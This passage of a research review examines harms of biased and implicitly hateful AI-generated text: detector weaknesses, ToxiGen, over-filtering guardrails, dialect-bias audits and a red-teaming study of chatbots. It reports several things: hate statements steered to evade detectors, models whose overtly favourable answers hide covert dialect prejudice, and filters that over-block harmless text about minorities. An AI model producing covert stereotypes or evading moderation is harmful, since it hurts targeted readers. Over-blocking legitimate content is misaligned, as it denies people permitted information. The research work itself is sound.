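The gap between 0.25 and 0.55 also shrinks when the comparison is fairer. Many single-event studies gave everyone the same bad news, such as a failed test, and varied only whether participants blamed prejudice or themselves. The two groups felt about equally bad (a difference of 0.02 SD), which lowers the single-event average. Studies of pervasive discrimination more often used reading and other second-hand methods, which tend to have larger effects regardless of content.

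| Studies compared | Single event | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 SD | 0.55 SD |
| Those with a neutral comparison group | 0.33 SD | 0.58 SD |
| Those using second-hand discrimination* | 0.42 SD | 0.52 SD |

*The single-event figure leaves out studies that varied only what participants blamed.

In the last row, the difference is only 0.10 SD. The 0.58 SD estimate is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.15. Six effects come from experiments that directly compared pervasive discrimination with a single event. They average 0.25 SD in the expected direction, but the confidence interval includes zero.

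Even so, the result may matter for AI-generated text. A reader might dismiss one condescending sentence from a chatbot as a glitch, but could find it more upsetting after reading that the system writes this way about people like them all the time. Much of the harm would then come from knowing about the pattern, and it could reach people who had never received such a sentence.

### Ambiguous against blatant prejudice

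A few experiments have set ambiguous prejudice against blatant prejudice directly. In the best known, Salvatore and Shelton (2007), in *Cognitive Costs of Exposure to Racial Prejudice*, tested 250 Princeton students, 122 of them Black and 128 White. The students read the files of four job candidates, followed by a human-resources officer's recommendations. For some students, the officer chose the strongest candidate. For the others, he passed over the strongest candidate, who was of another race, in favour of a weaker one of his own. His notes then differed:

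- In the ambiguous version, they did not mention race. One said that a candidate had good grades but in the wrong subject.
- In the blatant version, they complained that a Black candidate had joined too many minority organisations, or dismissed a White one as a typical product of a private school.

The students then took a Stroop test, in which they had to identify the colour of words on a screen, such as "red" in blue letters. The more a mismatch slows someone down, the less attention they presumably have to spare. Black students were slowed more than White students after the ambiguous notes, but less after the blatant ones. Salvatore and Shelton reason that Black students recognise open racism quickly and have ways of coping with it, but have to work out the reason for an ambiguous decision. White students may not notice the ambiguous case at all, and are unused to the blatant one.

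This fits Sue's explanation of why ambiguity hurts, but it is modest evidence. The interaction between the student's race and the type of prejudice accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. The data came from four samples, and students in two of them could be assigned to only two of the three versions. For Black students, the main test compared the ambiguous version with the other two combined, not with the blatant version alone. Salvatore and Shelton measured attention, not distress, and the students were reading about someone else's treatment. The notes in the ambiguous version were also harmless in themselves and were suspicious only because they justified an unfair decision.

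There seems to be no direct replication, and a related finding has failed to replicate. Ståhl, Van Laar and Ellemers (2012), in *The role of prevention focus under stereotype threat*, reported that stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group, first mobilises people's mental resources and then depletes them. Baník and Ropovik repeated the work in 2019 and found no difference in Stroop scores between people under threat and a control group. They weren't testing ambiguous prejudice, but their result is a reason to be cautious about similar Stroop effects.

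Whether subtle or overt prejudice looks worse may also depend on what researchers measure. Salvatore and Shelton cite work by Barreto and Ellemers in which subtle sexism made women anxious and passive, whereas old-fashioned sexism made them hostile and more ready to act. Overt sexism would therefore look worse in a study of anger, and subtle sexism would look worse in a study of anxiety. People's predictions of their own reactions may also be unreliable. Emmer and colleagues describe a suggestion by other psychologists that people overestimate how much blatant discrimination will hurt them and underestimate how much subtle discrimination will. If so, raters could get the order wrong even when they all belong to the group in question.

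### The yardstick of open hate speech

The meta-analyses of discrimination cover the people it targets. Research on hate speech has paid more attention to onlookers, and the evidence that explicit text does harm is stronger there. In an experiment Greenberg and Pyszczynski published in 1985, people watched a debate between a Black and a White speaker. Those who overheard racist comments about the Black speaker then judged him more harshly.

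Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, proposed how this might happen on a larger scale. In their account, people who see a lot of hate speech get used to it, then find it less offensive, think less of its victims and keep a greater distance from them. In two nationally representative surveys in Poland, with 1,007 and 682 people, those who met hate speech more often were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. The surveys can't show whether the exposure came first, because prejudiced people may seek out places where hate speech is common and may never have found it offensive.

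Soral and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 76 people. According to International Business Times' *Exposure to hate speech could make you more prejudiced, study finds*, students looked at five pages from web forums and judged how attractive and readable the design was. The task was a cover for showing one group hateful comments. Afterwards, that group was less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced than the control group. The experimental design is right for the question, but the sample was small. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about four times in ten, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

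Later studies reach similar conclusions, but their evidence is not much stronger. In *Media of Contempt*, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their news and questioned 628 people six months later. Heavy users of social media were more prejudiced against Muslims, and more inclined to see anti-Muslim hate speech as normal, than people who relied on traditional media. But the study examined social media use rather than hate speech itself, and social media users may have differed from the start. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (2023) describes a study in which exposure to hate speech weakened brain responses involved in understanding other people's pain. The participants were few, young and similar in education and politics. In *Hate Speech Epidemic*, an overview of the field, Bilewicz and Soral (2020) argue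 that derogatory language also radicalises people politically.

Across experiments, Madriaza and colleagues found that explicit hate speech worsened onlookers' attitudes by 0.41 SD. This estimate is uncertain, but it is still the most useful single figure, and it provides some randomised evidence that explicit hate speech affects onlookers' prejudice. The meta-analyses of subtle discrimination include no comparable estimate. Emmer and colleagues deliberately excluded experiments in which people witnessed discrimination against a group other than their own.

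The difference is greater still for violence. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, studied a radio station that called for violence against Tutsis during the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so reception was close to random. More people took part in the killing where reception was good, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of the overall violence to the broadcasts. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook, particularly in towns where more people used the site. They used internet and Facebook outages to check that social media was contributing to the attacks and not just reflecting local hostility.

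The Rwandan case is clearer evidence about explicit text because the station openly encouraged the killing. The German study is harder to classify because Müller and Schwarz measured anti-refugee sentiment by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. That count combines open abuse with insinuation and ordinary political complaint, so some of the effect could come from implicitly hostile posts. Researchers would have to sort the posts by how explicit they were to find out.

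## Implied hate written by language models

Software that detects hate speech has long been better at finding slurs than implied insults. This became an AI safety problem when developers began to rely on detectors to control language models. Models learn from text scraped from the web, some of it abusive, so developers used existing detectors to clean the training text and to check what the finished models wrote.

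Their usual choice was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that filtered training text with it and 61 that evaluated models with it. The paper reports that it systematically misses implied hate. It also scores only the first 501 characters, so a slight after that point in a staff review would not affect the score. If the same detector is used to filter the training text and evaluate the model, implied insults that get past the filter will probably get past the evaluation too, and the model will look safe.

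### How ToxiGen was built

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset intended to give detectors better training data. It contains 274,186 short statements about 13 groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and people with mental disabilities. About half the statements are meant to be hateful and half harmless. One hateful statement says that a group was bred for sport and entertainment and is good for little else.

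OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote all the statements. For each group, the researchers collected harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 a few at a time and had it produce more of the same kind. For about 14,000 statements, they also steered the wording towards sentences that a detector would misjudge, either by flagging harmless ones as hateful or by passing hateful ones as harmless.

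The harmless half is there because detectors had learned to treat any mention of a minority as a sign of abuse. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts. A detector trained on such data can score well without taking a sentence's meaning into account.

ToxiGen's labels are imprecise. Hartvigsen and colleagues classify 98.2% of its statements as implicit, but "implicit" means only that a statement contains no word from a list of profanities, so this includes statements from the harmless half of the dataset. They label a statement "hateful" if they prompted GPT-3 to produce hate, whatever it wrote. In a sample of statements from such prompts, human raters judged 68% of the ordinary outputs to be toxic, but only 40% of those steered to fool a detector, since the steering had often made the statements milder.

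For a more reliable test set, three crowdworkers rated how harmful each of 792 statements would be to anyone, from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive or abusive), first if an AI system had written it and then if a person had. They also judged whether the writer meant harm, whether the statement carried a positive stereotype and whether it claimed to be fact or opinion. They rated 30% of the statements as harmful. All three raters agreed on 55%, and at least two agreed on 93%. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought a human was the author. Harm ratings did not differ significantly between imagined human and AI authors.

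### What a ToxiGen score means

A detector's score on ToxiGen shows how well it agrees with these labels. The score is usually the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. HateBERT, a detector trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, scored 0.57 on the human-rated test set. Further training on ToxiGen raised that to 0.96, but on three sets of mostly human-written posts, its scores rose only from between 0.47 and 0.60 to between 0.66 and 0.71. The training helped with implied hate in general, but much of the gain was specific to ToxiGen's style.

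Developers also use ToxiGen to test models that write text, but the score then has a different meaning. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), for example, the developers prompted their model with ToxiGen material and measured the share of its replies that a detector flagged. That share can fall because the model writes less implied hate or because it writes implied hate that the detector misses.

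Neither score measures anything about readers. Hartvigsen and colleagues write that implicitly toxic language is often psychologically damaging, but they take this claim from earlier research. Their sources include Sue's 2007 article on microaggressions, Kanter's survey of White students in Kentucky, and the Polish work on hate speech. Kanter's survey didn't measure harm to anyone, and the Polish work exposed people to openly hateful comments.

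### Filters and models since ToxiGen

Recent audits show that commercial moderation products also miss implied hate. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through private channels to AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments, but only 6.8% of those from ToxiGen and another collection of implied hate. When the researchers added slurs to comments it had missed, it flagged every one.

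Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found a similar weakness. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others, but all five let through too much implied hate, especially about LGBTQIA+ people.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, asked whether a method that stops a model from writing openly toxic text also works on implied toxicity. The method, DExperts, adjusts the probability of each possible next word with the help of two extra models, one trained on harmless comments and one on toxic comments. Leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is:

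log P = log P(original model) + α × [log P(harmless model) − log P(toxic model)]

DExperts makes a word less likely if the toxic model favours it, and α controls how strongly. Surana and colleagues set α to 1.5. When the original model continued fragments of ordinary web text, 4.2% of its continuations scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. With DExperts, none did. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% of continuations still scored at least 0.5 with DExperts.

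Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implied hate, but their experiment can't really show this. They didn't run the original model on the ToxiGen prompts, so we can't tell how much toxicity DExperts prevented there. They also allowed longer continuations in that test, which gave the model more chances to produce toxic text.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API may miss implied toxicity, so the true failure rate could be well above 1.5%. It could also be lower, because Perspective API sometimes gives higher toxicity scores to harmless mentions of minorities, which are common in ToxiGen's prompts. The result is also weak evidence about the chatbots people use now, because the model tested was GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

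### From "hard to detect" to "a significant threat"

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* that language models can produce implied toxicity that widely used classifiers miss. They conclude that the models pose "a significant threat". Their experiments support this if it means that someone who wants to spread hate could use a model to get past moderators. But neither these experiments nor the audits provide evidence on how many people would read such text or what it would do to them.

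ToxiGen's raters easily recognised harm in many statements that detection software had passed. People may miss the harm in other statements too, and an insult that nobody notices is unlikely to cause the kind of distress that Emmer and colleagues found. An unnoticed stereotype might still affect what readers think of a group, but testing that would take a different experiment, one that measures their attitudes before and after reading.

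### Reading stereotypes about oneself

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured effects on readers. They studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom many Koreans regard as less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. The participants spent 45 minutes red-teaming a chatbot, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Their task was to get it to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Most chose ChatGPT, and the others used Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity.

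Participants judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts and failed in 16, and could not decide about the other 14. They filled in questionnaires just before and just after the task. The table gives the average change in questionnaire scores, divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

| Measure | Change | Size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Below 0.001 |
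| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 | Below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| – Feeling a worthy member of the group | Fell | 0.61 | 0.013 |
| – Belief that others value the group | Fell | 0.49 | 0.040 |
| – Own opinion of the group | Not significant | | 0.118 |
| – Importance of the group to one's identity | Not significant | | 0.086 |
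| Personal self-esteem | Not significant | | 0.241 |
| Positive mood | Not significant | | 0.708 |

These effect sizes aren't comparable with those in the meta-analyses, which divide by the SD of people's scores. Dividing by the SD of the changes, as here, usually gives a larger number. If scores before and after the task correlated at 0.8, for example, the rise in distress would be about 0.68 on the usual scale, which is still large. With ten tests, one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. The increases in distress and negative mood would easily remain significant after a correction for this, but the falls in collective self-esteem would not.

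Personal self-esteem fell by about 0.27 on the scale in the table, though Kim and colleagues describe it as stable. Twenty people are too few to tell whether a change of that size is real.

Participants rated the task's effort at 8.4 out of 10, its mental demand at 7.0 and their frustration at about 5.8. Those who were more frustrated tended to have a larger rise in negative mood (r = 0.54), and those who reported more effort tended to lose more self-esteem (r = −0.58). Those who were happier with their university tended to become less distressed (r = −0.45). These correlations are very imprecise because they come from only 20 people, so they are hints at best.

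The interviews were more mixed than the scores. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One said of the chatbot's remarks that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from society at large. Some began to suspect that other people privately thought the same, much as people in the experiments on pervasive discrimination came to believe that prejudice was everywhere. These reactions conflict with the idea that a slight hurts less when it comes from a machine. A reader who takes a chatbot's words for public opinion may find them harder to dismiss than one person's rudeness.

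Many participants also described gains. They were proud of a successful attack even when the reply hurt, and some felt relieved when the chatbot refused or defended people like them. They came to see their experience of discrimination as expertise, felt they were protecting others from biased AI, and said they would trust chatbots less in future. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. Kim and colleagues call these gains a greater sense of agency. Only the interviews support this, as no questionnaire measured agency, and positive mood didn't rise.

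The study had no control group, such as people red-teaming a chatbot about someone else's university, so it is impossible to tell how much of the distress came from reading the text. Participants also had to recall painful experiences and write prejudiced prompts themselves, which could be upsetting regardless of what the chatbot wrote. One participant felt ashamed after repeatedly trying and failing to make the chatbot call people like him inferior.

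How the researchers chose volunteers could bias the result in either direction. They looked for people who had already felt hurt by the stereotype, which may have made reactions stronger, but excluded anyone with signs of trauma, who might have reacted worst. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers did no long-term follow-up.

Much of the text was blatant. Some participants asked for insults and swearing and got them. But the most common problem they marked was subtler. In 35 cases the reply assumed that regional universities were inferior, and in 27 it presented discrimination as a fact of life. Participants found replies that used statistics especially hard to judge, and one said that such a reply left her feeling helpless. The study doesn't compare how distressing these subtler replies were with how distressing open insults were. It also can't show how often a chatbot would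 write either kind for someone who hadn't asked for it.

### Whether people notice biased text

Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, studied people who, unlike the Korean participants, were not looking for bias. They took 20 biased statements about men and women from Google's autocomplete suggestions in Spanish, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and mixed them with 20 statements of well-established fact, such as that women hold fewer positions of power. The 122 participants, all Spanish speakers, rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Some were told nothing about the mixed list's origin, some were warned that part of it came from AI, and some rated statements under both conditions in sessions five days apart.

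The warning made no significant difference to how much people agreed with the biased statements or how quickly they rated them. The median rating was 3, the neutral point, with or without the warning. People took about 0.3 seconds longer to rate the factual statements when they knew that some of the list came from AI. A general warning may make people hesitate over accurate text without making them more critical of biased text. But the warning didn't say which statements came from AI, so the experiment is a weak test of labelling individual sentences.

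Without the warning, people agreed less with the biased statements than with the factual ones, which had a median rating of 4. This suggests that they weren't simply accepting whatever they read. But they may have thought the biased statements were untrue without noticing the bias, and Serrano and colleagues didn't ask. A neutral rating also doesn't mean that someone rejected the statement. Men and women didn't differ consistently in how much they agreed, but only 32 of the participants were women. The study didn't test whether reading the statements changed anyone's opinion of men or women.

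### The cost of over-filtering

Strict filters, used as a precaution when harm to readers is uncertain, also remove harmless text about the groups they are supposed to protect. AutoMod, which missed most implied hate, blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. The five services in *Lost in Moderation* too often flagged replies that argued against hate, as well as slurs that minorities had reclaimed.

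In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in the tools that AI developers use. They ran sentences from the web through four filters for training text and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Several of the systems flagged a sentence about a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. The table shows how often each guardrail flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

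| Guardrail | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high partly because they cover only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged. The gaps between groups don't prove unfairness on their own, since web pages that mention women may contain more pornography than pages that mention men. In the most extreme result, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a list of sexual terms had also flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so many may have come from sexual material.

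Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guardrails, often because a sentence gave practical information, expressed a political view or represented a group. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The students also made some debatable choices, such as keeping an advertisement for call girls so that sex workers would remain visible, but the disagreement is too large to be explained by a few odd decisions.

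Stranisci and colleagues call the result "epistemic erasure", meaning that models learn less about marginalised people and then say less about them. Their argument has the same gap as the one about implied hate. The audit shows that systems flag text about these groups, but the researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text or ask anyone in the groups how the loss affects them. They do cite earlier work in which similar filtering made models perform worse for the communities concerned. *Lost in Moderation* cites research on social media that links the wrongful removal of posts about disability to self-censorship and to users leaving the platforms.

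Over-filtering could matter even if each mistake is minor. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot writes a million replies that mention minorities, and one in a thousand contains an implied insult. A filter that catches 80% of the insults and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless replies would stop 800 insults and 19,980 harmless replies, or about 25 harmless replies for every insult. Whether the filter does more good than harm depends on how much an implied insult hurts compared with a refusal to discuss someone's identity. Better detectors would improve the ratio, which is why ToxiGen includes as many harmless statements as hateful ones. Making an existing detector stricter would usually catch more insults but also block more harmless replies.

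## Dialect bias and biased advice

The woman in the staff review can lose a promotion because of a sentence she never reads. This harm depends on whether an AI system rates her below an equally good colleague and whether somebody acts on the rating. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

### Hofmann's dialect test

The best-known evidence that language models rate people unequally concerns dialect. More than 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), which, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) explains, has its own consistent grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether models treat people who write in AAE differently from people who write in Standard American English (SAE). They adapted an older method from linguistics, in which listeners hear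 recordings in two dialects and judge what the speakers are like. The AI version has four steps:

1. Take two texts with the same meaning. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version begins "I am so happy".
2. Put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to various adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", as the next word.
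4. Compare the probabilities for the two dialects across many pairs of texts.

For any adjective, the comparison is:

association with AAE = average of log [P(adjective after AAE text) ÷ P(adjective after SAE text)]

A positive score means the model links the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after an AAE tweet and 0.2% after its SAE version, that pair would score 0.41.

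Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 matched pairs. They added a set of unmatched tweets because people who speak different dialects tend to write about different things. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and asked Americans to pick words describing ethnic groups. In three of the older models, the five adjectives most strongly linked with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three words were also among people's top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with AAE were more negative than the stereotypes in any of the human studies.

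When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the same models produced much more favourable words. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the top open associations, such as "brilliant", were all positive and the top covert ones were all negative.

Hofmann and colleagues blame training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies steer the model. This discourages openly racist replies, but common training sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03. The training therefore widened the gap by making the open stereotypes more favourable. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models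 trained this way show stronger covert prejudice, but the change in covert stereotypes in this comparison was not statistically significant.

### Hypothetical jobs and trials

The next experiments tested decisions instead of adjectives. When the models had to match writers to occupations, they linked AAE least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the link with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

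In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, the only evidence was a text the defendant had written in either AAE or SAE. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of the AAE cases and 62.1% of the SAE cases. In a second trial, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They favoured death in 27.7% of the AAE cases and 22.8% of the SAE cases.

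These figures are easy to overinterpret because they count how often one word was more probable than another, so a slight change in probability can turn a life sentence into a death sentence. No court would convict someone because of a tweet about bad dreams, but the models had no option to say that the evidence was irrelevant. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are artificial, but argue that the bias may already matter in hiring, because some employers use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

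The experiments are better evidence that the models had learned a stereotype about African American English in particular. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the results.

### How newer models fare

All those models are now old. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a similar test of 19 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, run between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in an AAE and an SAE version. The table shows how much more or less often they said yes to the AAE version than to the SAE version.

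| Question | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The gap in professional tone is very large, but it's the least surprising of these results because many employers would also call "ain't" unprofessional. The answers on intelligence and hireability are more worrying because they are judgements about the person based on style.

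Törnberg's AAE texts may exaggerate the problem. Törnberg created them by systematically applying a list of dialect features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produced stronger stereotypes. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which artificial AAE produced smaller effects than real AAE.

Törnberg also tested the effect of names by inserting them into 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, and the advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points. This reverses the usual result for human employers and differs from an earlier University of Washington audit, in which three models ranking résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't prove that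 the bias has gone. The models Törnberg tested still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points.

Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected for names because auditors can easily check them, while bias against a dialect is harder to spot. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't compare models trained in different ways. Whatever the cause, a company that tested its system only by swapping the names on résumés could conclude that it was fair to Black applicants and miss a dialect gap ten times as large as the name gap and in the opposite direction.

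A model can also stereotype people in flattering language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models used an extremely positive tone while reproducing stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing.

Other recent studies show that dialect bias varies a lot in size. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of Hofmann's work with 15 pairs of sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between janitor and software engineer, it picked janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE writers but split almost evenly for the SAE writers. Two smaller models showed little or no difference on this question. The sample is tiny, and the sentences are imperfectly matched. In one pair, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which changes the tone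 as well as the dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most gaps between the dialects were small to moderate. When they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the gaps usually grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues argue that side-by-side rating is closer to hiring, where a system ranks applicants against each other. But real applicants don't submit the same message in two dialects, which leaves dialect as the only difference to rate, so the comparison probably overstates the effect on a real shortlist. Side-by-side rating also didn't consistently widen the gap in other versions of Llama.

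In the same study, telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting Hofmann, but the two studies tested different things. In Hofmann's open condition, the models were asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally's kept the tweet and added the name of the dialect. A model could well produce compliments about the group and still give a low rating to a tweet labeled AAE.

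The smallest effects come from a study of housing. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) measured how strongly ten open-weight models linked adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady" with possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives by 0.18 SD and Nigerian Pidgin by 0.12 SD, while Nigerian Standard English, a more prestigious variety, lowered it by 0.21 SD. For comparison, they replaced the dialect texts with trivial facts, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Dialect changed the probabilities only modestly more than these facts did.

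Some of the apparent prejudice against Nigerian Pidgin may also be confusion. The models predicted Pidgin poorly, which may have disturbed their probabilities for all sorts of words. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, and it raised "reliable" more than "unreliable" for a tenant, which a stereotype usually wouldn't do. A few results do look like stereotypes, such as the 68% rise in the probability of "corrupt" for a tenant.

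A dialect can even work in a user's favour. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences about sensitive subjects such as race and religion. Stating that the user was Black led to more refusals, while writing the request in AAE or Singaporean English almost eliminated refusals. The answers to dialect requests were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative in tone. But each dialect appeared in only one fixed instruction, and the AAE one opened with "Yo", so the models may have been reacting to a casual request as much as to a dialect.

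### Audits that found little or nothing

The most careful recent audit of medical decisions found no racial or sex bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in pain and had them rate the pain and decide on treatment. The researchers changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or signalled with a name. The first study used four open-weight models and six cases. The second used 17 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and added 50 cases written by clinicians.

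None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pain ratings are strong evidence against a large bias, because they rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale in every comparison. The opioid results are weaker evidence, because the first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points and so could have missed a serious bias. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

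The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One system gave the same White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%, although differences in software and prompts may explain some of that gap.

Young and Matthews also review earlier audits, which are mixed:

- GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on race and gender.
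- GPT-4 and Gemini showed no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real hospital cases.
- Five commercial models changed their emergency triage decision in 10% to 44% of cases when only the patient's gender changed.
- In another triage audit, psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.
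- In an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, where applications differed only by name, none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Whether the models had to rate or rank the applications mattered about as much as the names did.

Some of the positive results may be noise. Models often give a different answer when the same prompt is rerun, and one medical system did so 8.7% of the time. An audit that changes the gender or dialect in a prompt and counts the changed answers therefore needs to measure how many would have changed anyway. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that six models gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Some of those differences may also be noise, and a changed label could be a more favourable one.

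These null results don't contradict the dialect studies, because Young and Matthews tested names or stated race, not dialect. Their models were also given a medical history, symptoms and vital signs, whereas Hofmann's were given only a tweet. People rely on stereotypes most when they know little else about a person, and the same may be true of language models. If so, the risk would be greatest in quick screening based on little information, such as scoring a short message from a possible tenant.

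### When people follow biased advice

A biased recommendation does no harm to an applicant if the reader ignores it. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested whether people ignore such advice in four online experiments with 782 participants. Participants chose words to describe the character of young White men and women in photographs. After 24 faces, they did the same for 24 new ones with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system analysing the photographs, but that the researchers had prepared in advance.

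Without advice, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Advice that followed the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that went against them reversed it. Both effects appeared in all the experiments, whether the advice came as highlighted words or as short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions with no gender slant removed the participants' bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth.

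Allan and colleagues also conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice that challenges stereotypes. In the second experiment, the bias in people's choices was 46% as large as the bias in stereotyped advice, but only 29% as large as the bias in counter-stereotyped advice. These figures include the stereotyped bias people started with, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If people began with a bias 8.5% as large as the advice's and then moved equally far in either direction, the results would be exactly 46% and 29%. The difference is therefore weak evidence that people resist challenges to stereotypes.

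GPT-3.5's prose descriptions conveyed stereotypes no better than highlighted words alone, although they did make counter-stereotyped advice more effective. When advice follows a stereotype, most of its influence seems to come from the recommendation itself, and the subtlety of the wording may not matter much.

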